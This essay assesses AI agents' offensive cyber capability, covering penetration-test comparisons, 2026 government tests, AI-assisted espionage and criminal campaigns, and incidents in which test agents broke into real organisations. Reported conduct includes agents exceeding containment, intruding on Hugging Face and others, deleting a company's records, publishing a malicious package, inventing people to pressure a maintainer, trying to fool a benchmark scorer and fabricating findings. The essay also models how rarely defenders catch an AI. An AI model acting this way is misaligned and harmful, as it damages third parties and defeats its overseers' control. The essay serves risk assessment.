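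Each valid flaw earned points for severity, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw, and more points for difficulty. A tester who exploited a flaw scored *D* + *E* + *W*, where *D* is the difficulty of detecting the flaw, *E* the difficulty of exploiting it and *W* its severity points. A tester who only confirmed that the flaw existed scored *D* − 0.2*E* + *W*. A critical flaw with both difficulties at 3 was worth 14 points if exploited and 10.4 if only confirmed.

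| Rank of 15 | Tester | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
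| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Codex was the only existing agent to beat any of the professionals, and it beat two. Three other existing agents found nothing. Two of them refused the task, and the third, Incalmo, stalled while still surveying the network.

ARTEMIS's second place does not depend much on the scoring formula, since it would also have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. But each version of ARTEMIS ran only once, and the winning professional had studied the network from outside before the official start, so the order of the top few could easily have been different. The scores imply that ARTEMIS confirmed at least two of the nine valid flaws it found without exploiting them.

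Lin and colleagues point out that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version came seventh, and barely half of its reports were valid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, so in 2025 an agent about as good as the best professionals cost almost as much as they did.

### Size and losing track

Most of the existing agents failed because the network was so large. Codex gave up after 17 minutes, according to *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025), an account by one of the study's leaders. Codex and CyAgent mostly reported flaws that an ordinary scanning program would find, then lost track of the larger task.

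GPT-5 did much better inside ARTEMIS, where it beat half the professionals. ARTEMIS is a harness in which one model supervises others, keeps a list of tasks and takes notes, and a separate component checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. On a set of capture-the-flag hacking puzzles, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, it scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. The puzzles did not measure the skill that mattered most on the real network, which was keeping track of a long and scattered job. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *From Controlled to the Wild* that current benchmarks give little guidance about which agents will do best on real targets. Several of them work for a company that sells such testing.

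Incalmo had an even larger gap between the laboratory and the live network. In a test on simulated networks, it reached its targets in 37 of 40 cases, while the next best system managed 3 (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*). On Stanford's live network it found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid plan of tasks, and ARTEMIS coped with the same network using the same model, GPT-5. Real networks therefore did reduce performance, as people who emphasise friction would expect, but organising the agent's work better removed much of the drop.

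Markovic's article describes a review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026, which found that agents still usually fail by losing track. They can handle single stages of an attack, but then keep using a password that has expired or a route through the network that no longer exists. In one benchmark, the agents completed only 31% of attacks from start to finish. An old network whose staff change things without recording them would presumably make agents lose track more often.

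Broad tasks also cost more. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that agents solved fewer challenges, and spent 2 to 2.5 times as much on each success, when they were told to search a whole site for weaknesses without a named target. Those were artificial challenges on a single site, so the effect on a network of 8,000 machines could be quite different.

Unlike a person, ARTEMIS could also split its work among several agents, with about three running at once on average and eight at its peak. One of the strongest professionals noticed a promising server, decided to look at it later and never did, whereas ARTEMIS started investigating such finds immediately. It was still submitting flaws after eight and a half hours, by which time all the professionals had stopped. An AI would therefore examine more of a large, messy network than people do.

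### False positives

Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid reports. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22 reports in total, of which seven were invalid, including one duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a system with a factory password, when the system had rejected the password and returned ARTEMIS to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen this immediately. The wider review found the same problem in many agents, which treat plausible-looking output as proof that an action has worked.

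How much a false positive harms an intruder depends on how soon the intruder notices it. An AI that wrongly believes it has logged in will usually find out when its next step fails, having lost some time and perhaps left an entry in a log. It could take much longer to notice a mistake about an effect, such as wrongly believing it has secretly changed a salary. False positives are therefore a modest obstacle to getting in and spreading, but probably a much larger one to producing a precise effect.

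### Graphical screens and an outdated server

Eight of the professionals found they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-control device with a graphical web page. ARTEMIS, which worked through text, examined the same kind of device, reported some minor faults and moved on. When Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, including this one, it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty was recognising what was worth pursuing. This agrees with the *RangeFactory* experiment, where models did much better when told which programs to attack.

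In one test, outdated equipment gave AI an advantage over human professionals. Six professionals found a serious weakness in a server with a modern management page. An older server had the same weakness, but its page was so outdated that current browsers refused to open it. According to Lin and colleagues, the professionals gave up. Both versions of the AI agent ARTEMIS got in because they did not depend on a browser.

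The older server is only one case, but it is the study's most direct evidence about legacy systems, and it counts against the idea that old equipment is safer because it is awkward to use. The server's age hindered people because their browsers refused to open its page. The university's own staff would presumably have had the same problem if they had tried to open the page to fix the server.

The obstacle for the agent is the graphical interface, though, whatever the system's age. An old program that shows everything through windows and menus could have stopped ARTEMIS as firmly as the modern device did. Lin and colleagues expected agents that can operate a graphical screen to remove much of this difficulty. In *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a human operator had to describe the screen to the older of two agents.

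### How far the result has aged

ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's GPT-6 models have since beaten AISI's hardest cyber range (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). A current model in the same harness would very probably find more flaws on the Stanford network, and might well beat every professional. The study's results are better read as a minimum for current agents than as an estimate of their ability.

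The study's list of weaknesses may also be out of date. The review of 111 studies suggests that agents were still checking their work unreliably and losing track of what they were doing in 2026, but papers generally appear months after the models they test. No later public comparison of AI agents with professionals on a working network seems to exist, so it is unclear how much of the gap in false positives has closed.

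### Tests in 2026

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes AISI's search of its own research platform. For two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of the platform, which had the same defences as the real one but no real users or data. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access.

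At a cost of less than £150, one model found a five-step route to other users' data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. In this case the model learned something important about the system that the engineers did not know, whereas people who emphasise friction tend to assume that staff know their system better than any intruder could.

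The models did worse when they only read the platform's code. They produced more warnings of serious flaws this way than by any other method, but many of the flaws were minor or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate compromises by the engineers, and protections elsewhere in the system already dealt with others. This method was the easiest to set up, but it took the most staff time because the most experienced engineers had to spend so long sorting the warnings.

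An agent working on the running system could test its guesses, which partly made up for not knowing what the engineers knew, but testing also makes an intruder easier to detect. A basic commercial alarm system detected nothing, while a more advanced one flagged the agent's repeated attempts to use credentials and some unexpected traffic. An alert stops an intruder only if somebody acts on it, and the exercise did not measure how fast staff would have reacted. The platform was a modern cloud system, so the result is stronger evidence about complex systems than about old ones.

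British government departments ran into the same problem with unchecked warnings on a larger scale. In a month-long pilot, nine organisations used AI to search their published code and identified 407 weaknesses for £13,000, or about £32 each, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. This burdens defenders more than attackers, because a defender has to examine each warning before dismissing it, while an intruder needs only one finding that works, provided that nobody notices the failed attempts.

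Accounts of a test on classified American systems are harder to use as evidence. In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had run Anthropic's Mythos model against some of their own systems and that it had found vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Senator Mark Warner went further, saying after a briefing by the head of the National Security Agency that Mythos had broken into "almost all" of the agency's classified systems within hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems*, which cites The Economist.

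The two versions differ on whether the model got into the systems. Either version is hard to compare with the other tests without knowing what access the model started with or whether anyone was defending the systems. Even the weaker version suggests that well-funded organisations have flaws an AI can find quickly, which fits the result from Zero Energy.

Commercial tests would provide more evidence if companies let AI work alone. Pogorelec's *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (2026) describes a survey by CREST, an industry body for security testing firms. The survey found that 81% of firms offering tests modelled on real attackers used AI beyond the experimental stage, but gave it limited autonomy. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the identity-management company got its best results when experts and agents worked together.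 A successful commercial test may therefore reveal little about what the AI could have done without the experts.

### Where the rules of a test matter

Stanford's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that the network's defences would otherwise have blocked. So, in terms of the earlier calculation, the study measured something close to *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, while keeping *c*, the chance that defenders end the operation, near zero.

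The ten-hour limit probably made the agents look weaker, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks and a misaligned AI might have months. But it also favoured whoever could search a large network fastest, which helped ARTEMIS against the professionals.

The scoring rewarded testers for finding many flaws, whereas an intruder needs to find one good flaw and exploit it. The best professionals were more likely to use a flaw to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. The study is therefore stronger evidence about finding ways in than about spreading, although all testers started with a student's account and so didn't have to gain initial access. The rules also barred them from deceiving staff, which could have provided another way in.

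The testers didn't have to make any system do something useful for an attacker, so they could take control of a server without learning what the department used it for. The test doesn't show how long an agent would take to find that out.

Accidental damage, such as locked accounts or a crashed machine, could also alert the staff. The review that Markovic describes recommends that future tests measure such disruption and check that agents restore whatever they change. Only five of the 111 studies in the review looked at whether an agent can keep its access after gaining it.

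## What attackers using AI have done in practice

Unlike penetration testers, criminals and spies work without agreed rules or their victims' permission. A skilled, state-backed spying group ran one of the best-documented campaigns involving AI, and a criminal with limited technical ability ran another. Investigators saw the attackers' side of both operations, so the accounts cover failures as well as break-ins.

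### An espionage campaign using Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its AI model, Claude, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The company confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

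Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved a few steps, such as breaking in, using stolen credentials to spread, and taking data out. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

The estimate is based on the pace and volume of the activity, so it measures Claude's share of the work but not its share of the difficult work. Someone who spends ten minutes deciding whether a break-in is worth the risk may contribute more than an AI that spends four hours looking for an opening. Still, approving a step usually takes less skill than carrying it out, and the approvals may have reflected a spy agency's caution more than weakness in the model. The campaign is therefore fairly good evidence that an AI could break into a network and spread through it with little human help.

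It is harder to judge from this case how often an AI would fail. If "a handful" means about five, the group got into roughly one target in six. But Anthropic was banning the group's accounts during its ten-day investigation, which may have cut some intrusions short, and it may have been unable to confirm others that succeeded. Anthropic also doesn't explain why the other attempts failed. Good security, confusing networks or the model's own mistakes could each have kept the count low.

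The group wanted information, which takes little local knowledge to steal. Claude could sort the stolen data by its likely value to a spy. Anthropic found signs that the group then handed its access to other teams for longer operations, but doesn't say whether those teams used AI. An AI trying to stay in a network for months would have to carry out those longer operations too.

### Fabricated findings

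Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Fabrication, like the false positives in the Stanford test, is a smaller obstacle when success is easy to check. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a blog post by David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, who argues that attackers' work suits automated tools because it has a clear measure of success, such as whether a break-in worked. An AI has no comparable way to check whether a stolen document matters. Fabrication would therefore be a bigger problem for an AI trying to steal secrets than for one trying to run copies of itself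 on stolen computers, since the second could check whether the copies ran.

A misaligned AI would have no human operator to check its claims. It could have a second copy of itself check them, but both copies might well make the same mistake. ARTEMIS checked its own findings and still submitted some false ones.

The models in Anthropic's account date from 2025, and their successors are clearly better at finishing long attacks. Nobody checked GPT-6.2 Astra's work on AISI's Zero Energy network, and any false findings did not stop it. In December 2026 Britain's NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. But there seems to be no public count of how often the newer models fabricate findings during real attacks. They may fabricate less or only recover faster.

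### Reasons for scepticism

Anthropic had an interest in the story, since it sells AI and ends its account by urging defenders to adopt AI. It names no victims and publishes no technical traces that outsiders could use to check its account. It admits that it can see only how people use Claude, but thinks the case probably reflects how other leading models behave. A sceptic could add that the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, so Claude mostly supplied speed and labour.

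The 80–90% figure is best treated as rough, because there is no evidence for it that outsiders can check. The attackers' use of ordinary tools is a weaker objection. If those tools were enough to get into large companies and government agencies, the attackers did not need better ones, which is roughly what people who emphasise weak security would predict. Anthropic also gained nothing commercially by admitting that its model fabricated results.

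*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, September 2026) reports a more general scepticism among experts, who think established security and policy measures can largely control the risks. That may be true of organisations that take those measures, but some, such as a council with an eight-year-old payroll server, have not.

### A low-skilled attacker and 600 devices

In the other campaign, an attacker with AI encountered both kinds of organisation. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably after money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, this attacker used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries, or about 15 devices a day. Organisations use these devices to guard the boundary between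 their own network and the internet.

AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the devices' software. The devices' owners had left the management pages open to the internet, protected by weak passwords without multi-factor authentication. The attacker then stole complete databases of credentials from several organisations and targeted their backups, which may have been preparation for ransomware.

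The attacker also got a description of each victim's network from the devices' stored settings. This weakens the argument from missing documentation, at least for spreading. Even if a company's staff never drew a map of the network, some of its equipment has to store part of one to work. But the settings would not show what each server was for.

AWS says that on meeting strong defences, the attacker "simply moved on to softer targets rather than persisting". The attacker's notes record repeated failures, some because victims had installed the relevant updates and some because known flaws did not affect the versions that victims were running. The notes also described important systems at one breached organisation as "well-protected".

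AWS reports that the attacker repeatedly failed against "non-standard" targets as well as hardened ones. The AI services gave technically accurate instructions, but the attacker struggled when a network differed from the plan, and the AI-written tools failed in unusual cases. An oddly configured network could therefore have stopped this attacker even if its security was poor. AWS doesn't say how many failures were due to odd configurations, and most of its examples involve well-maintained systems.

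A more capable AI acting alone might have handled the odd cases better. Here, the AI worked through a person with limited skill, who could not work out why an attempt had failed. An agent that sees the error message itself can immediately try something else.

Moving on also suited the attacker's aim, since there were hundreds of easier victims. If an AI seeking money or computers did the same, good security at one company would mostly lead it to attack another.

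### The rise in late 2026

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026) reported that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that organisations in several sectors have reported incidents. The attackers used software built for authorised security testing, along with either cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

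The agency said that the tools had changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks, but that none of the weaknesses were new and a typical attacker gained no new capability. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could now be found "in minutes". Some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

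The weaknesses Faisal lists include default passwords, missing login checks, and credentials that staff accidentally left in stored code. Few of these depend on a system's age, since a company founded last year can also leave a password in its code. The NCSC's findings are therefore stronger evidence that poor security helps an AI than that old equipment does.

The tools are noisy and easy to detect because they try every opening and credential they find. They also learn from each failure immediately. They make attempts very quickly but probably raise *c*, the chance in the earlier calculation that each attempt leads to detection. Martin also reports the agency's warning that future tools might be quieter.

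Security companies, like the UK's cyber agency, were seeing a rise in AI-assisted hacks (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). By 1 December, American, Swiss, Italian and German authorities had published warnings that familiar attacks now move faster and reach further (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*).

The security company CrowdStrike found that one group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries and compromised 140 targets in 11 days (Kapko, 2026, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*). If each target was a separate organisation, the success rate was up to 70%, compared with about one in six in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed. Better AI may explain part of the difference, but the groups may also have chosen very different targets, the companies may count compromises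 differently, and Anthropic interrupted the earlier campaign.

### Reconciling the dates

The NCSC's November finding seems to contradict Martin's earlier reporting. On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin again wrote that experts had not seen a corresponding rise. Both statements are the reporter's own words, not quotes from the NCSC.

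The earlier statements compare attacks with the surge in newly discovered flaws, whereas the NCSC's post is about attacks on weaknesses that have existed for years. They can all be true if attackers mostly ignored the new flaws and used AI to exploit old ones faster.

Attackers already had far more flaws than they used. In September, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, highlighted research covering 253,912 publicly listed flaws (Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). The researchers found confirmed exploitation of 3,769, or about 1.5%. The true share is probably higher because some exploitation goes unnoticed, but a thousand more flaws would not necessarily produce many more attacks.

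Timing explains some of the rest. The annual review that the NCSC launched on 3 November covers the year to 31 August (NCSC, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026), so the period it covers ended just before the rise began. By 22 September, the rise had lasted at most three weeks. Victims also need time to notice an attack, and investigators need more time to establish that AI was involved.

AI-assisted attacks can become more common without the total number of attacks rising. If a gang that used to break into ten companies a month by hand now breaks into ten a month with AI, AI-assisted attacks increase but the total stays the same. The phrase "a marked rise" doesn't quantify the change, so it is unclear how much of it is new activity.

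### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, was one of the victims that autumn. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed on 19 November that it had detected an "AI-generated cybercampaign" on 22 October (Cameron, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*, 2026). This was the first attack using an AI tool that the EU had reported, according to an Associated Press story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

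The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) lists payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation among the services affected. The Commission itself took several services offline as a precaution, so it is unclear how much of the disruption the attackers caused directly.

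This distinction might not matter to an AI that only wanted disruption. The attackers only had to give the Commission a reason to stop trusting its systems. Detection, which usually works against an intruder, may have caused some of the harm here.

The precautions may also have worked. Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. Nobody has publicly explained what the attackers wanted, so we can't tell whether they succeeded. *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the full extent of the damage was still unclear when most services were running again.

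The AI's share of the work is uncertain too. "AI-generated" could describe an agent that ran the whole attack or a person who used AI for parts of it. POLITICO reported that CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's institutions, had identified a freely available AI hacking tool, which the Commission has not named. According to an FBI warning that Martin quotes, some intrusions with the same tool have gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access "in under three hours". That figure covers only the fast cases, so it can't be used to estimate the average.

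The Commission had already disclosed two other breaches in 2026, in January and March, and officials have not linked the three. Getting in did not require AI, though AI may have made it easier.

### Which attacks become public

Public records overrepresent careless attackers. AWS learned so much about the FortiGate campaign because the attacker had left plans, source code and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. A more careful attacker might have got further into the better-defended networks without being publicly reported.

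This bias could be large. Suppose half of all successful intruders are noisy and half are quiet, and that defenders notice 80% of the noisy ones but only 10% of the quiet ones. Noisy intruders would then make up 89% of the known cases, and someone who studied only those cases would overestimate how easy AI attackers are to detect.

Failed attacks that go unrecorded bias the record in the opposite direction. A company that an AI tried and failed to break into may never learn of the attempt, or may not report it. Accounts based on victims' reports, such as the NCSC's, therefore show that many organisations could be breached, but not how many withstood an attempt. The AWS and Anthropic accounts are more useful here because they draw on the attackers' own activity, and both describe many failures.

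AI developers' accounts of attacks may become rarer. Anthropic could watch the spying group because the group used its model. An attacker who runs a downloadable model on rented computers leaves no record with any AI developer, and the NCSC says attackers are already using such models. Investigators would then have to rely more on victims, who see less of the attacker's failures.

Security companies also have something to sell. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hackers, warned in October that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous over the following year (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). AWS ends its account by recommending several of its own products. Government agencies compete for budgets. Martin reported that the NCSC's annual report announced £130 million for two AI projects, one to find weaknesses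 across the economy and the other to detect and block attacks.

An organisation with these interests would be tempted to exaggerate how powerful AI attackers are, and would have less reason to say that ordinary precautions work. Yet AWS calls strong basic security the most effective defence, and the NCSC says best practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen. These statements make it more credible that the attackers mostly got in through weaknesses the owners could have fixed.

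In the known cases where the aim is clear, the attackers wanted information or money. A campaign against Mexican government bodies that also involved a water utility is more informative about physical equipment. People started every attack described here, whereas a few other intrusions in 2026 began without any human ordering them.

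## What AI systems have done unasked on real systems

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI, Meta and Google all disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during hacking tests. No person had chosen those targets, so these cases are closer to what a misaligned AI would do than the campaigns that people ran. But the agents had been told to hack, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that an AI system asked to hack will do so.

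### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on a hacking benchmark when agents running on them broke into Hugging Face's production systems. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

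They did little with this access. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem connected with hacking benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, though the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. An employee who worked on the investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

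Investigators disagree about what the agents were after. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the agents were trying to get the benchmark's solutions. METR and the research firm Redwood Research, which studied the agents' records at OpenAI's request, concluded that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the two groups concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, the agents were seeking information rather than a precise effect.

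The agents still had to navigate Hugging Face's network, which they had never seen, and OpenAI says they found new ways to attack it without access to its source code. This is evidence against the idea that an unfamiliar live network will usually stop an AI. But Hugging Face runs a modern cloud platform, so the case is much weaker evidence about a network with 20 years of unrecorded changes.

METR and Redwood identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. After one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using the same method within hours. This real intrusion gives some support to Krueger's argument that copies of an AI would pool what they learned.

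So many agents also attract attention. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service on 4 July and an alert led staff to the agents the next day, but tests resumed on 7 July and the episode continued. titotal expects flawed AIs to give themselves away through failures of this kind, and this one exposed the agents but didn't stop them.

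### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An AI system that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts flagged the signs, and the company announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to start its own investigation. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

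A monitoring tool at OpenAI had already flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to the agents, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. The British Library's staff made a similar judgement about their first warning. Signs of an attack may be even easier to dismiss at a company that is running hacking tests, because staff expect to see them.

Hugging Face also succeeded only in part, because the agents had spread through several groups of servers over a weekend and read the five datasets by the time the company stopped them. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response had been slower than that.

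The case gives a very rough value for *c*, the chance that defenders catch the AI on a given attempt. Hugging Face grouped the recorded actions into about 6,280 clusters. If each cluster counts as one attempt and only the last led to detection, *c* is about 0.00016, well below the 0.001 used earlier for a poorly monitored network. An AI that succeeded on one attempt in ten would then complete 32 steps about 95% of the time. The true value was probably higher, since some of the recorded actions took place outside Hugging Face's systems and staff may have noticed the agents before the last cluster. One intrusion is also too few to establish an average. Still, a company may miss thousands of an AI's actions before catching it.

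Axios reports that on 19 July OpenAI's agents also used a recently disclosed flaw to extend their access within OpenAI, read 956 stored secrets and eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. The route to power that Karnofsky describes for a misaligned AI depends heavily on the security of companies like OpenAI. The agents had the advantage of starting inside, but a misaligned AI might well start there too.

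### Ordinary ways in

OpenAI's agents used zero-days as well as exposed credentials. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems over the summer, in most cases by more basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026, during a test run by Irregular. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real company. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. It stopped when it identified the companies as real.

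After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes these intrusions to weaknesses such as poor passwords and pages that required no login. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records, and disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Each run in the four incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

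In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public library of Python software. The library's security system removed it after about an hour, which is fast by most standards, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company that examines such packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

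| Who ran the models | What the agents did | Who noticed first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Entered Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face | Several days at most |
| AISI | Tried to add malicious code to a public project | The project's maintainer, then AISI | Up to three days for AISI |
| Anthropic | Entered several organisations | Anthropic, in a search of old records | Up to seven months |
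| Irregular, testing Google's model | Entered three companies | Apparently Irregular | About two months |

Anthropic managed to reach two of its first three victims, and neither had noticed anything. The sample is very small, but it fits the view that an AI able to choose its targets would find many that nobody is watching. It also suggests that records based on victims' reports omit many successful intrusions.

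None of these cases required old equipment, so they, like the NCSC's November findings, are better evidence about poor security than about legacy systems.

The AI systems also benefited from confusion in the arrangements meant to contain them. Claude and Gemini were online because of mistakes and misunderstandings between the AI companies and Irregular. A source told Sabin that the two sides had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

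### The code that a maintainer refused

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI had been running seven models on two cyber ranges, and its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Some agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent.

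In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was also suspicious opened the code only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm. It stopped all the runs within an hour of its own alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

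This attempt failed because the agent needed somebody's consent. Most intruders don't need consent, but one that wants other people to run its code may have to ask a project's maintainer to accept it. How well this protects users depends on how carefully the maintainer reviews the code. AISI considers that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An old project whose only maintainer is overworked, or no longer reads proposed changes closely, would offer less protection.

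Human review worked better in some cases than in others. The maintainer had to judge one proposed change before it took effect, and refusing it had little downside. OpenAI's on-call staff had to interpret ambiguous activity that was already under way, and stopping the test would have interrupted their colleagues' work. A council that discovers something odd on its payroll server the day before payday is in a position more like OpenAI's.

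Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, thinks commentators have treated incidents with different causes as the same. OpenAI's agents got out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected their models to the internet by accident, and AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he told Scientific American. AISI had general security monitoring, which eventually raised the alarm, but it had nothing designed to watch the agents as they worked.

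### Obstacles sent the agents elsewhere

Several of these attacks began when an agent got stuck. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude could not reach the fictional target it was supposed to attack, so it looked for others. One model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among the hardest 22% of the benchmark, and the agents had concluded that some of them were impossible. Some of AISI's prompts led agents to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed.

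Friction therefore changed what these agents attacked as well as slowing them down, much as good security led the FortiGate attacker to choose less secure targets. An AI that cannot understand a council's payroll server might attack the council's payroll supplier instead, if that would serve its aim equally well.

Impossible tasks only partly explain this behavior, because some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to finish the task as intended. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for reaching a goal by unintended means, which could have taught them to look for such means.

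Practical obstacles outside the target also slowed the agents. Mythos 5 had to open an account before it could publish its package, and it tried several times, without success, to get money for a phone number it thought it needed. Eventually it found a way to do without one. Identity and payment checks delayed this model but did not stop it, though stricter checks might have.

### What the models believed

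The developers or testers had switched off safeguards that the released models normally have. Anthropic says the filters on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. As with Zero Energy, this caveat matters less for a misaligned AI, which might first act during such a test, before its developer has added the safeguards or learned what the model can do.

It is also unclear how far the models knew their targets were real. Anthropic's prompts had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. In July the company accepted that its models had mostly believed this, but it later withdrew that explanation as too confident. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but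 assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

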